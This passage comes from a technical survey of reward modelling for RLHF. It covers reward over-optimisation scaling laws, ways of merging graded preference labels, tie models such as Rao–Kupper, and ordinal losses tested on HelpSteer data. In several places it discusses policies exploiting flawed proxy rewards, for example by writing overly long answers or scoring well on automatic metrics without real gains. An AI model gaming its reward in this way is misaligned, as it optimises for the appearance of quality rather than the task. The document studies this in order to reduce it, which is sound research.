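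Random error in the scores doesn't necessarily make quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so average quality still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score. To explain the fall, they point mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, for which the proxy's scores become unreliable. Errors that aren't normally distributed could also cause it. In the three-option example, the error from a single hard label can be far larger than any real difference in quality, so the highest score may belong to an option that annotators have barely tested.

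### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models and a single round of labelling. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times could add βd ln k to the final gain, if α and β stayed the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some over-optimisation remained.

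Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data more precisely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Using each response in only one pair and training for a single pass avoided the repetition that had caused overfitting in InstructGPT.

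The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, although ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter. When Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, the √(ln M) curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

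They also derive an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ s√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the labels contain no more information. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this happens at a KL divergence of about 6.4, roughly that of best-of-1,600 sampling. The limit is the same for perfect and noisy labels.

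### Why a reward model can overfit little and still mislead the policy

Tests for overfitting use new comparisons that resemble the training data, but a policy is optimised towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand and is otherwise perfect. At most 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is at least 99.8%. But best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of generating at least one overrated response, and when it does, it will usually select one. Rounding the scores would not help, because the error is much larger than the small differences that rounding removes.

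The size of a proxy reward's error is not enough to predict the outcome of optimising against it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but they rank the responses correctly, so best-of-n still chooses the best one.

A policy can also produce answers outside the range that the labels cover. Gao and colleagues use response length as an example. Suppose that longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, and that every answer in the preference data has fewer than 300 words. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer would be right on every held-out comparison, and the policy would learn to write 1,000 words. Finer labels would not prevent this, because annotators would correctly say "much better" when one answer was much longer. With coarser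 labels, the longer answer would still win each comparison. The developer needs judgements of longer answers, which repeated rounds of labelling can provide.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a large difference between reward models' accuracy and their usefulness in creative writing. They trained language models as judges that read two stories and name the better one, rather than return a number. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, while others answered immediately. A larger gold judge supplied the training labels and rated the policies.

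At every model size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating from the gold judge. In one setting, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training. More training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version produced a worse policy.

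The two kinds of judge had different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. The gold judge also answered immediately, which may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare the best stories from both groups, it preferred those from the immediate-answer group in only 42 of 80 cases. The gold judge could also give high ratings to policies with obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the immediate-answer group's highest-rated policy began with the same line.

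## Merging preference grades after they are collected

Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 language models chose the better of two responses and then graded the difference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers trained the reward model only on pairs with one of the top two grades and discarded the others because the responses were too similar. The Llama 2 loss included a margin term to widen the reward gap for stronger preferences, but the developers removed it for Llama 3 because it helped less as they collected more data. "Significantly better" and "better" therefore had the same effect on training.

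OpenAI had merged grades a few years earlier for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected comparisons on a five-option scale from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". They then merged "much better" with "better" and gave ties a target of 0.5, which left three possible labels and lowered the maximum information in each from 2.3 bits to 1.6. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the 21,500 or so comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Annotators also rated details such as coherence and unsupported claims, but training the reward model to predict some of these as well did not significantly improve its validation accuracy.

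Merging grades erases part of the label but keeps every pair, unlike discarding. Close pairs can still be useful for training, although reward models' low accuracy on them is one motive for discarding them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that accuracy fell steadily from pairs labelled "significantly better" to those labelled "negligibly better" or "unsure". But if 55% of people prefer response A, even a perfect reward model will match a single annotator's choice only 55% of the time, and it still needs some evidence that the two responses are close.

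Discarding ties and near-ties also changes the mix of prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because any model can answer an easy question and an objective one often has a single right answer. A developer who discards them will probably lose more simple factual prompts than creative ones.

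### The theoretical case for finer labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue for keeping the grades. They turn each grade into a target between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie. Their central assumption is that the labels for a pair of responses, A and B, average to the share of people who prefer A, whatever scale the annotators use. They defend this with the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that individual errors cancel out when averaged over a large group.

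Suppose 80% of people prefer A. In the simplest model that satisfies the assumption, each annotator gives either a or b, the nearest scale values below and above 0.8, with probabilities that make the average label 0.8. The variance of a label is then (0.8 − a)(b − 0.8).

| Scale | Labels when 80% prefer A | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%) or 0.5 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.06 |
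| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 (20%) or 0.75 (80%) | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The scales in the table have a property that Liu and colleagues call hierarchical expectation, which means that random rounding can turn the finer labels into the coarser ones without changing their average. The rounding adds noise but no information. Going from five levels to three, each 0.75 becomes either 0.5 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Going from three levels to two, each 0.5 becomes either 0 or 1 in the same way.

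Their theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random patterns. To calculate it, give each of the n training comparisons a random sign s, either +1 or −1. For every reward model that training could produce, multiply its loss on each comparison by that comparison's sign and average the results. Then take the highest average that any of the models achieves. The complexity R is the expected value of this maximum over random signs and random training data:

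R = E[ max over models of (1/n) × Σ sᵢ × lossᵢ ]

A very flexible class has a large R because it will contain a model whose losses happen to be high where the signs are positive and low where they are negative. A standard result shows that, on average, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most 2R, even for the model in the class that overfits most.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under hierarchical expectation, R is no higher with the finer labels than with the coarser ones. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so random rounding leaves each model's average loss unchanged. But the maximum over models is taken after the rounding, so the model that attains it can depend on how the labels happened to be rounded. R can therefore be higher with the coarser labels, because an average of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

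In an example with one comparison and two models, one model gives A a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. Here R is half the expected difference between their losses. With a label of 0 or 1, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so R is 1.10. A tie gives both models the same loss and adds nothing to R, so on the three-level scale R falls to 60% of 1.10, or 0.66. The five-level scale also gives 0.66, which is why the theorem is stated as "lower or equal". The theorem also concerns only an upper limit on overfitting. Finer labels can lower that limit, but a particular reward model could still overfit more with them.

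### Random rounding and real merging

A developer who merges grades uses a fixed rule rather than random rounding. When 80% of people prefer A and annotators use the five-level scale, every label is 0.75 or 1. Both mean that A is better, so a rule that keeps only the winner always records 1. The merged label has a variance of 0 and a bias of 0.2. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the labels to average 0.8 on every scale. It shows that random rounding can't reduce the complexity, but leaves open whether a fixed rule can.

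The errors of the two procedures also change differently as we collect more labels. The table shows the expected squared error when we estimate the true preference of 0.8 by averaging several labels of equivalent pairs.

| Labels averaged | Forced choice | Three levels, random rounding | Fixed merge to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| 16 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

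For a single label, the fixed merge has the lowest error, which favours merging because most preference datasets contain few labels for any one kind of pair. With four labels it is no better than a forced choice, and with more it is worse, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. The merged label also gives the right winner every time in this example, whereas a forced choice is wrong 20% of the time. However, merging loses information about the strength of a preference. If the annotators' grades always fall on the right side, true preferences of 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1.

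Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse a fixed merge of this kind. In their model, m annotators each give every example a yes-or-no label, following the same underlying linear rule with random errors. They compare a classifier trained on all the labels with one trained only on the majority vote. The share of "yes" votes is effectively a graded label, which majority voting rounds to 0 or 1.

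Keeping all the labels is better than taking a majority vote if the classifier's assumptions about the errors are right. The variance that matters for choosing the right class then falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of annotators, compared with 1/√m for the majority vote. Quadrupling the number of annotators would cut that variance to about a quarter with all the labels and to about half with the majority vote. The majority-vote classifier also becomes overconfident, because its coefficients grow in proportion to √m. In a reward model, the equivalent would be score gaps that double when the number of annotators quadruples. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty for moving away from the initial model.

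The comparison reverses if the assumptions are wrong, for example because annotators differ in reliability. The classifier trained on all the labels then stops benefiting from extra annotators, while the variance of the majority-vote classifier continues to fall as 1/√m. Merging can therefore protect a model from wrong assumptions about annotators' errors, though the merged classifier remains overconfident. In all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, on two real datasets and a large, partly simulated one, the majority vote produced worse-calibrated predictions and more classification errors. In practice, then, the loss of information seems to have outweighed the gain in robustness. None of these datasets contained preference data for language models, and HelpSteer3-Preference has only three to five annotators per pair, so √m is about 2.

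### Experiments with simulated grades

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on about 77,000 of the 80,000 pairs in a preference collection published by Skywork, a developer of open reward models. They needed the same pairs labelled on several scales, so they simulated the annotators. They scored both responses with an existing reward model, converted the score gap into a probability that response A is better, and randomly rounded that probability to a label on each scale. The five-level scale was 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A fourth set of labels used the exact probability.

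They then trained two small language models, one from the Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, as reward models. The table gives the models' accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
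| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Finer labels also helped on held-out pairs from the training source. Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from adding a tie to the two-level labels, which accounted for 3.5 of the 5.2 points Llama gained and 3.4 of the 4.6 Gemma gained. Similarly, if true preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding a middle value removes 75% of the label variance from random rounding, leaving only 25% for further grades to remove.

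The size of the first step depends on how noisy the simulated two-level labels are. Liu and colleagues divided the score gaps by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that about half of the three-level labels would be ties. When A is the better response and the true preference is p, the chance of a tie is 2(1 − p) and the chance that a two-level label is wrong is 1 − p, so about a quarter of the two-level labels are wrong. No three-level label favors the worse response, because random rounding never moves a label past 0.5.

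The two-level reward models therefore trained on data with 25% errors, and the others on data with none. This is a reasonable imitation of asking annotators for a forced choice instead of a grade, but not of merging grades a developer already has. Keeping only the winner of each exact probability would have produced no wrong labels, and none of the four conditions tests this. The accuracy gains are evidence about which options to offer annotators, but only weak evidence about what to do with their answers afterwards.

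The simulated annotator also had an advantage over people, since Skywork's developers had trained it on the same preference data. The exact-probability condition amounts to distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one's predictions, so the small model can pick up what the larger one learned from the original human labels. A reward model also satisfies the averaging assumption by construction, but human annotators may not. If all of them call A "slightly better" and the developer gives this grade the value 0.65, the labels will average 0.65 even when 80% of people prefer A. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of these reward models, so the results concern accuracy and not over-optimisation.

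### Ties in the training data

The same researchers also tested how many ties a dataset should contain by varying the share of ties from 0 to 100% in datasets of 32,768 pairs. Including some ties improved the reward models, even though each tie replaced a pair with a winner. Ties can teach a reward model which differences don't matter. The benefit can't continue to 100%, though, because a model fits a dataset of only ties best by giving every response the same score.

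This can matter more for a policy than accuracy suggests. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for generated video. Annotators marked each of 250,000 videos as a pass or a fail on qualities such as physical plausibility, so the labels didn't distinguish between passing videos. The usual training method pairs a pass with a fail and trains the model to score the pass higher. It doesn't compare passing videos with each other, so the reward model can score one far above another because of an irrelevant feature. Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos as ties, with a target of 0.5. They then used each reward model to train the video generator HunyuanVideo.

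| Reward model used to train the generator | Reward-model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With ties between passing videos | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With ties and a pass/fail loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Adding ties raised the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it more than doubled the generator's improvement in human fidelity, a measure of how realistic the people in the videos look. The training algorithm probably explains part of this. It generates several videos for each prompt and favours those that score the most standard deviations above the group's average, so one video with an anomalously high score can dominate an update. With ties in the data, the top-ranked videos stood out less from their groups.

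The last row of the table shows that taking this further can make results worse. Lian and colleagues added a second loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail. Accuracy stayed the same, but the average score gap between passing and failing videos shrank by about a fifth, and motion quality fell below the level reached without ties. They suspect that the scores had clustered around two values and no longer reflected small differences in quality. They also did not treat two failing videos as a tie, because one may be slightly flawed and the other far worse.

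These results are the most direct evidence that treating good responses as equal can reduce over-optimisation. However, they come from video, and the two quality measures are automatic scores, which a generator could also exploit. The experiment also did not merge any grades. Its annotators never ranked the passing videos, so it compared treating those videos as equal with leaving their order unconstrained.

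### Can merging remove a bias toward length?

Merging grades is most promising against a bias that affects only fine distinctions between grades, such as a slight preference for longer answers. If annotators never call an answer "much better" for its length alone, turning every "slightly better" label into a tie should remove the bias and keep the clear preferences.

We can test this with a simple model of how annotators choose a grade. An annotator's impression is the true difference in quality, plus 0.2 in favour of the longer response, plus random noise. The noise follows the logistic distribution that the Bradley-Terry model implies. An impression beyond 1 in either direction becomes "much better", and anything between −1 and 1 becomes "slightly better", which the developer later turns into a tie. For two responses of equal quality, the chance of each merged label is:

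longer wins: σ(0.2 − 1) = 31%

shorter wins: σ(−0.2 − 1) = 23%

tie: the remaining 46%

Merging the grades does little to reduce the bias towards longer responses, because most of that bias was in the "much better" labels, which merging left alone. The "slightly better" labels were split almost evenly, with 24% of all labels slightly favouring the longer response and 22% the shorter one. Noise often pushes an impression over the threshold, and a small constant preference for length makes it cross more often in favour of the longer response.

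Dropping the ties slightly strengthens the length bias. The longer response wins 57% of the remaining labels, up from 55% before merging. If the developer instead keeps the ties with a target of 0.5, the best-fitting reward gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16. But the same merge would reduce a true quality difference of 1 to a gap of 0.80. Both shrink by about a fifth, so length matters as much relative to quality as before.

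With less noise, merging works as intended on equal pairs:

| Noise, relative to the original | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Tie | Longer wins in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 23% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 1% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 88% |

At a quarter of the original noise, merging turns a 69% preference for the longer response into a tie in 95% of cases. For this to happen, annotators would have to pick the better response 98% of the time when the true difference is exactly at the threshold for "much better" and length plays no part. If the same people judged such a pair twice, they would favour the same response about 96% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a small study in which annotators did so only 74% of the time, even for pairs first rated "much better".

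Even with very consistent annotators, merging only moves the length bias to the edge of the tie band. It removes the bias between equal responses but creates one between responses of clearly different quality. At the lowest noise level in the table, a response that is better by 0.9 makes an average impression of 1.1 if it is also the longer one, and it wins 73% of the time. If it is the shorter one, the average impression is 0.7, and it wins only 5% of the time and otherwise nearly always ties. In a forced choice, the better response would have won almost every time in both cases.

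Merging grades could still help overall if the two responses in most pairs were nearly equal and few pairs lay close to the threshold. Otherwise it would be better to correct for length directly, for example by estimating its effect on the labels and subtracting it.

### Models with a tie category

Instead of giving ties a target of 0.5, a developer can model the tie as a third possible answer. Rao and Kupper proposed the best-known version in 1967. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, it is an ordered logit with symmetric cutpoints, which is also the model behind the length example. If g is the reward gap in favour of A, then:

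P(A wins) = σ(g − ln θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − ln θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The parameter θ is greater than 1 and sets the width of the tie band. With θ = 5, two equal responses tie two-thirds of the time. A gap of 1.39, equivalent to an 80% preference in a forced choice, gives 44% wins for A, 51% ties and 5% wins for B. If ties count as 0.5, these labels average 0.70 rather than 0.80, which violates the assumption that Liu, Pan and colleagues make about averages. The ordinary loss would fit a gap of 0.84 to these labels. The Rao–Kupper model would recover 1.39 if θ is right.

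Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of a tie depend on the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths, where strength is e raised to the reward. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It notes that Davidson's version, unlike the Rao–Kupper version, preserves the ratio of wins to losses. Dropping the ties leaves the bias in place under either model. If annotators followed Davidson's model in the length example, the longer response would have 55% of the decided labels, the same share as in a forced choice.

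*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from a tie category but left human-labelled ties to future work. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such labels. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, and they could declare a tie on each criterion. The researchers trained one reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper model, setting θ to 5. To score each model on data with ties, they chose the tie threshold that gave it the highest accuracy.

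| Quality judged | Ties included: ordinary | Ties included: tie category | Winners only: ordinary | Winners only: tie category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with the prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |

Adding a tie category made the reward model much better at recognising ties in visual and motion quality but hardly changed how often it picked the right winner. The ordinary model, which had no tie category, gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the model with the category kept most of those gaps near zero. A policy could exploit the larger gaps, but a test that counts only winners would have missed this difference. Because the ordinary loss has no tie outcome, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the Rao–Kupper formula from the benefit of training on tied pairs.

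## Reward models trained on human preference grades

The Rao–Kupper model turns a reward gap into one of three answers. Graded comparisons usually have six or seven, and a developer who wants to use them all must decide how "much better" should affect training differently from "slightly better". The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats the two the same. Using it on graded labels merges all the grades that favor the same response, so any experiment that compares it with a loss that uses the grades also tests merging.

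### Losses for graded labels

Let g be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For ordinal regression, l and u are the thresholds just below and just above the grade.

| Loss | Formula | Best gap for one "much better" label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(g) | none |
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | none |
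| Scaled | −m log σ(g) | none |
| Soft label | −t log σ(g) − (1 − t) log σ(−g) | 2.94 if t = 0.95 |
| Regression on ratings | (reward − rating)² for each response | the difference between the ratings |
| Ordinal regression | −log(σ(u − g) − σ(l − g)) | none, because the top grade has no upper threshold |

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as including each "much better" pair three times in the training data. Neither loss limits the gap, so keeping the grades this way doesn't remove the problem with hard labels.

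The margin and scaled losses differ mainly in which pairs they emphasise. Training responds to the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. For a "much better" label, the slopes are:

| Current gap | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong by three points) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The scaled loss has most of its effect on serious mistakes and little on pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The margin loss has almost the same effect as the ordinary loss on serious mistakes, but it keeps widening gaps that are already large.

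Grades also help resolve conflicting labels. Suppose the training data contain two equivalent pairs, one labelled "A much better" and the other "B slightly better". The ordinary loss fits a reward gap of 0, since each response has one win. The margin loss fits a gap of 1 in A's favour, the scaled loss 1.10, and soft labels of 0.95 and 0.65 give 0.62. Merging the grades would discard the evidence that A is probably better.

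### The same responses rated and compared

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the labels or from the responses. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators both rated two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 and then compared them. The comparisons used the same six grades as the later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, with no option for a tie.

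The researchers filtered the answers in the same way, which removed the 10% of pairs with widely spread answers and the 22% whose average rounded to 0. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. It was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after they removed outlying answers and widely spread pairs, and 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. Part of this rise is automatic, because the three closest of five answers would agree better than all five even if people answered at random. But the filtering seemed to help training. A reward model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the filtered data, 92.7 when the researchers put the widely spread pairs back, and 92.3 when they also used all the answers.

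The ratings and comparisons had a correlation of 0.90, though the same people gave both in one sitting. About 27% of all pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs. Roughly 12% of all pairs therefore had a usable preference that the ratings didn't show. Another 7.4% had different ratings but no overall preference.

Annotators were told to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed the prompt equally well, and "much better" if only one was correct. Merging these grades would give a preference for tidier formatting the same label as a preference for the right answer. Annotators were also told to choose the shorter response when two seemed otherwise tied, so the "slightly better" labels include a deliberate preference for brevity. The scaled loss gives these labels a third of the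 weight of "much better" labels.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on the 2,985 comparisons in RewardBench. They trained some models only on the graded comparisons, and others first by regression on the helpfulness ratings and then on the graded comparisons. A model trained by regression alone scored 93.0.

| Loss for the comparisons | Comparisons only | Regression first |
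|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (grades merged) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Keeping the grades raised the score by about one point with the scaled loss and by almost nothing with the margin loss. After regression, only the scaled loss improved on the starting score of 93.0. This suggests that ratings and comparisons carry partly different information, but that developers need a suitable loss to benefit from both.

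These differences are small enough for chance to matter. With 2,985 comparisons, a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point. The score reported for each loss is also the highest RewardBench score from runs at three learning rates, with up to four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) tested per run. Losses with equal averages can also have different strengths. The margin loss scored 94.6 on safety against 90.5 for the ordinary loss, but did worse on difficult chat comparisons and on reasoning.

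The grades didn't prevent overfitting either. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for only one pass, because further passes greatly increased validation loss and lowered RewardBench scores. They trained the regression models for two passes but did not test whether regression overfits more slowly. Squared error does set a definite target for every response, whereas all three losses in the table keep falling as the gap between two responses' scores widens. Accordingly, the regression model's predictions mostly stayed within the 0-to-4 range of its training data, while the best Bradley-Terry model, whose weights the researchers had also extrapolated beyond the end of training, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

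### Learning the thresholds between grades

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all require a developer to choose numbers for the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate them from the data, using an ordered logit model with seven grades and six thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and that A's reward is one point higher than B's. The model then predicts these labels:

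| B much better | B better | B slightly better | Equal | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |

Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to maximize the probability of the annotators' grades. If the thresholds were fixed at these values, "A slightly better" would be most probable at a reward gap of 1 and "A better" at a gap of 2.25, each halfway between two thresholds.

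Learning the thresholds removes these limits, because the rewards and thresholds can grow together. At a gap of 1, the loss on "A slightly better" is 1.41. If we double every reward and threshold, the gap stays in the middle of the same interval, but the loss falls to 0.77. Multiplying the original values by ten reduces it to 0.01. The noise in the model has a fixed size, so scaling up the rewards and thresholds makes the predictions more confident. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up further always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it.

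Without a penalty, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds made both settle at stable values. The number of grades was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the penalty.

The researchers compared this method with the simpler losses on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for eight passes over the data and kept the checkpoint that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. Their most successful version forces the thresholds to be symmetric, so that "A much better" and "B much better" require equally large gaps. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

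| Data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

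Symmetric thresholds came first in three of the six cases. Their average was 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss, 75.4% for the margin loss and 73.8% for soft labels. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they came first in four of six. But each figure comes from one random seed, and the results vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the losses. For example, letting the thresholds be asymmetric lowered the RewardBench average by more than three points, although it adds only three parameters to a model with billions.

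The table has no column for the ordinary loss, so it compares ways of using the grades but doesn't show how much merging them would hurt performance. Afsharrad and colleagues report one comparison with the ordinary loss, using Llama on HelpSteer2. The ordinary loss produced 433 errors on RewardBench, and symmetric thresholds produced 282, or 35% fewer.

They also report that the threshold model's average error was 87% smaller. When the ordinary model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 points for the threshold model. The largest errors were about 20 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the threshold model. They take this as evidence of better calibration, but the two models' scores are on different scales, because the penalty keeps the threshold model's rewards small and nothing in the ordinary loss limits reward size.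 Dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would make its average error equally small without correcting any of its rankings.

In both models, the largest error is about five times the average, as we would expect if the errors had a similar distribution on different scales. A fairer test would divide each model's errors by its typical score gap on correctly ranked pairs, or compare the probabilities that the models assign. The difference in scale doesn't affect the fall in the number of errors, which depends only on which response scores higher.

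### How well the models learn the grades themselves

A reward model can rank pairs well and still overfit the grades. On HelpSteer2, the symmetric threshold model predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of training pairs but only 29.7% of test pairs. Its prediction was within one grade for 95.7% of training pairs and 72.5% of test pairs.

The test results are only slightly better than guessing. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 22% of pairs have an overall grade of 0 (equal) and another 33% have a grade of 1 or −1. If the test pairs have a similar distribution of grades, a model that always predicted 0 would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. Much of what the threshold model learned about exact grades in training therefore did not carry over to new pairs.

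Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other losses. With these thresholds, the models predicted the exact grade for only 11% to 16% of test pairs, worse than always answering "equal". They conclude that rewards and thresholds must be learned together. Another likely cause is that the models had memorised many training pairs, which produced wide reward gaps on those pairs. Thresholds fitted to these gaps would be too far apart for new pairs.

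One of their label-noise experiments better shows how much neighbouring grades matter. They randomly moved training labels on HelpSteer2 one grade up or down, so that "slightly better" became either "equal" or "better". The top grades could only stay the same or move inwards. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 82.8% with this noise applied to a quarter of the labels, 82.9% with half, 80.8% with three-quarters and 84.6% with all of them.

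The researchers suggest that the learned thresholds absorbed the shift. But a coin toss decided the direction of the shift for each label, and the same thresholds apply to all pairs, so they can't undo a shift that differs from pair to pair. Their explanation would be plausible if every annotator had been one grade too generous. More likely, the upward and downward moves cancelled out across similar pairs. The shift also never turned a preference for A into a preference for B, and RewardBench only tests which response the reward model scores higher.

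Replacing labels with completely random grades did much more harm. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. A random grade favours the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses the preference in about a fifth of the pairs.

These results suggest that a developer could merge neighbouring grades without making the reward model much worse at picking the preferred response. Changing "slightly better" and "much better" to "better" moves each label by at most one step, and the experiment moved nearly all labels by one step. But merging could affect reward gaps differently. The experiment's random shifts left the average label almost unchanged, and the model still predicted the original grades of validation pairs about as well as before. A fixed merge always moves "slightly better" up and "much better"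 down, so the model would lose much of its evidence about how strong each preference is.

### A nine-point scale for the model's output

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the labels as pairwise choices but makes the reward model's output coarser. For each response, the model assigns a probability to every whole-number rating from 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If A is equally likely to be rated 7 or 8, and B 6 or 7, A has a 75% chance of winning because its rating is higher in three of the four combinations.

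Training still moves the winner's ratings up and the loser's down, but the gap between them cannot exceed eight points. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary loss on four benchmarks. The final score is the average of the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so it can still take any value between 1 and 9. Using only the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 percentage points, mainly because many responses tied.

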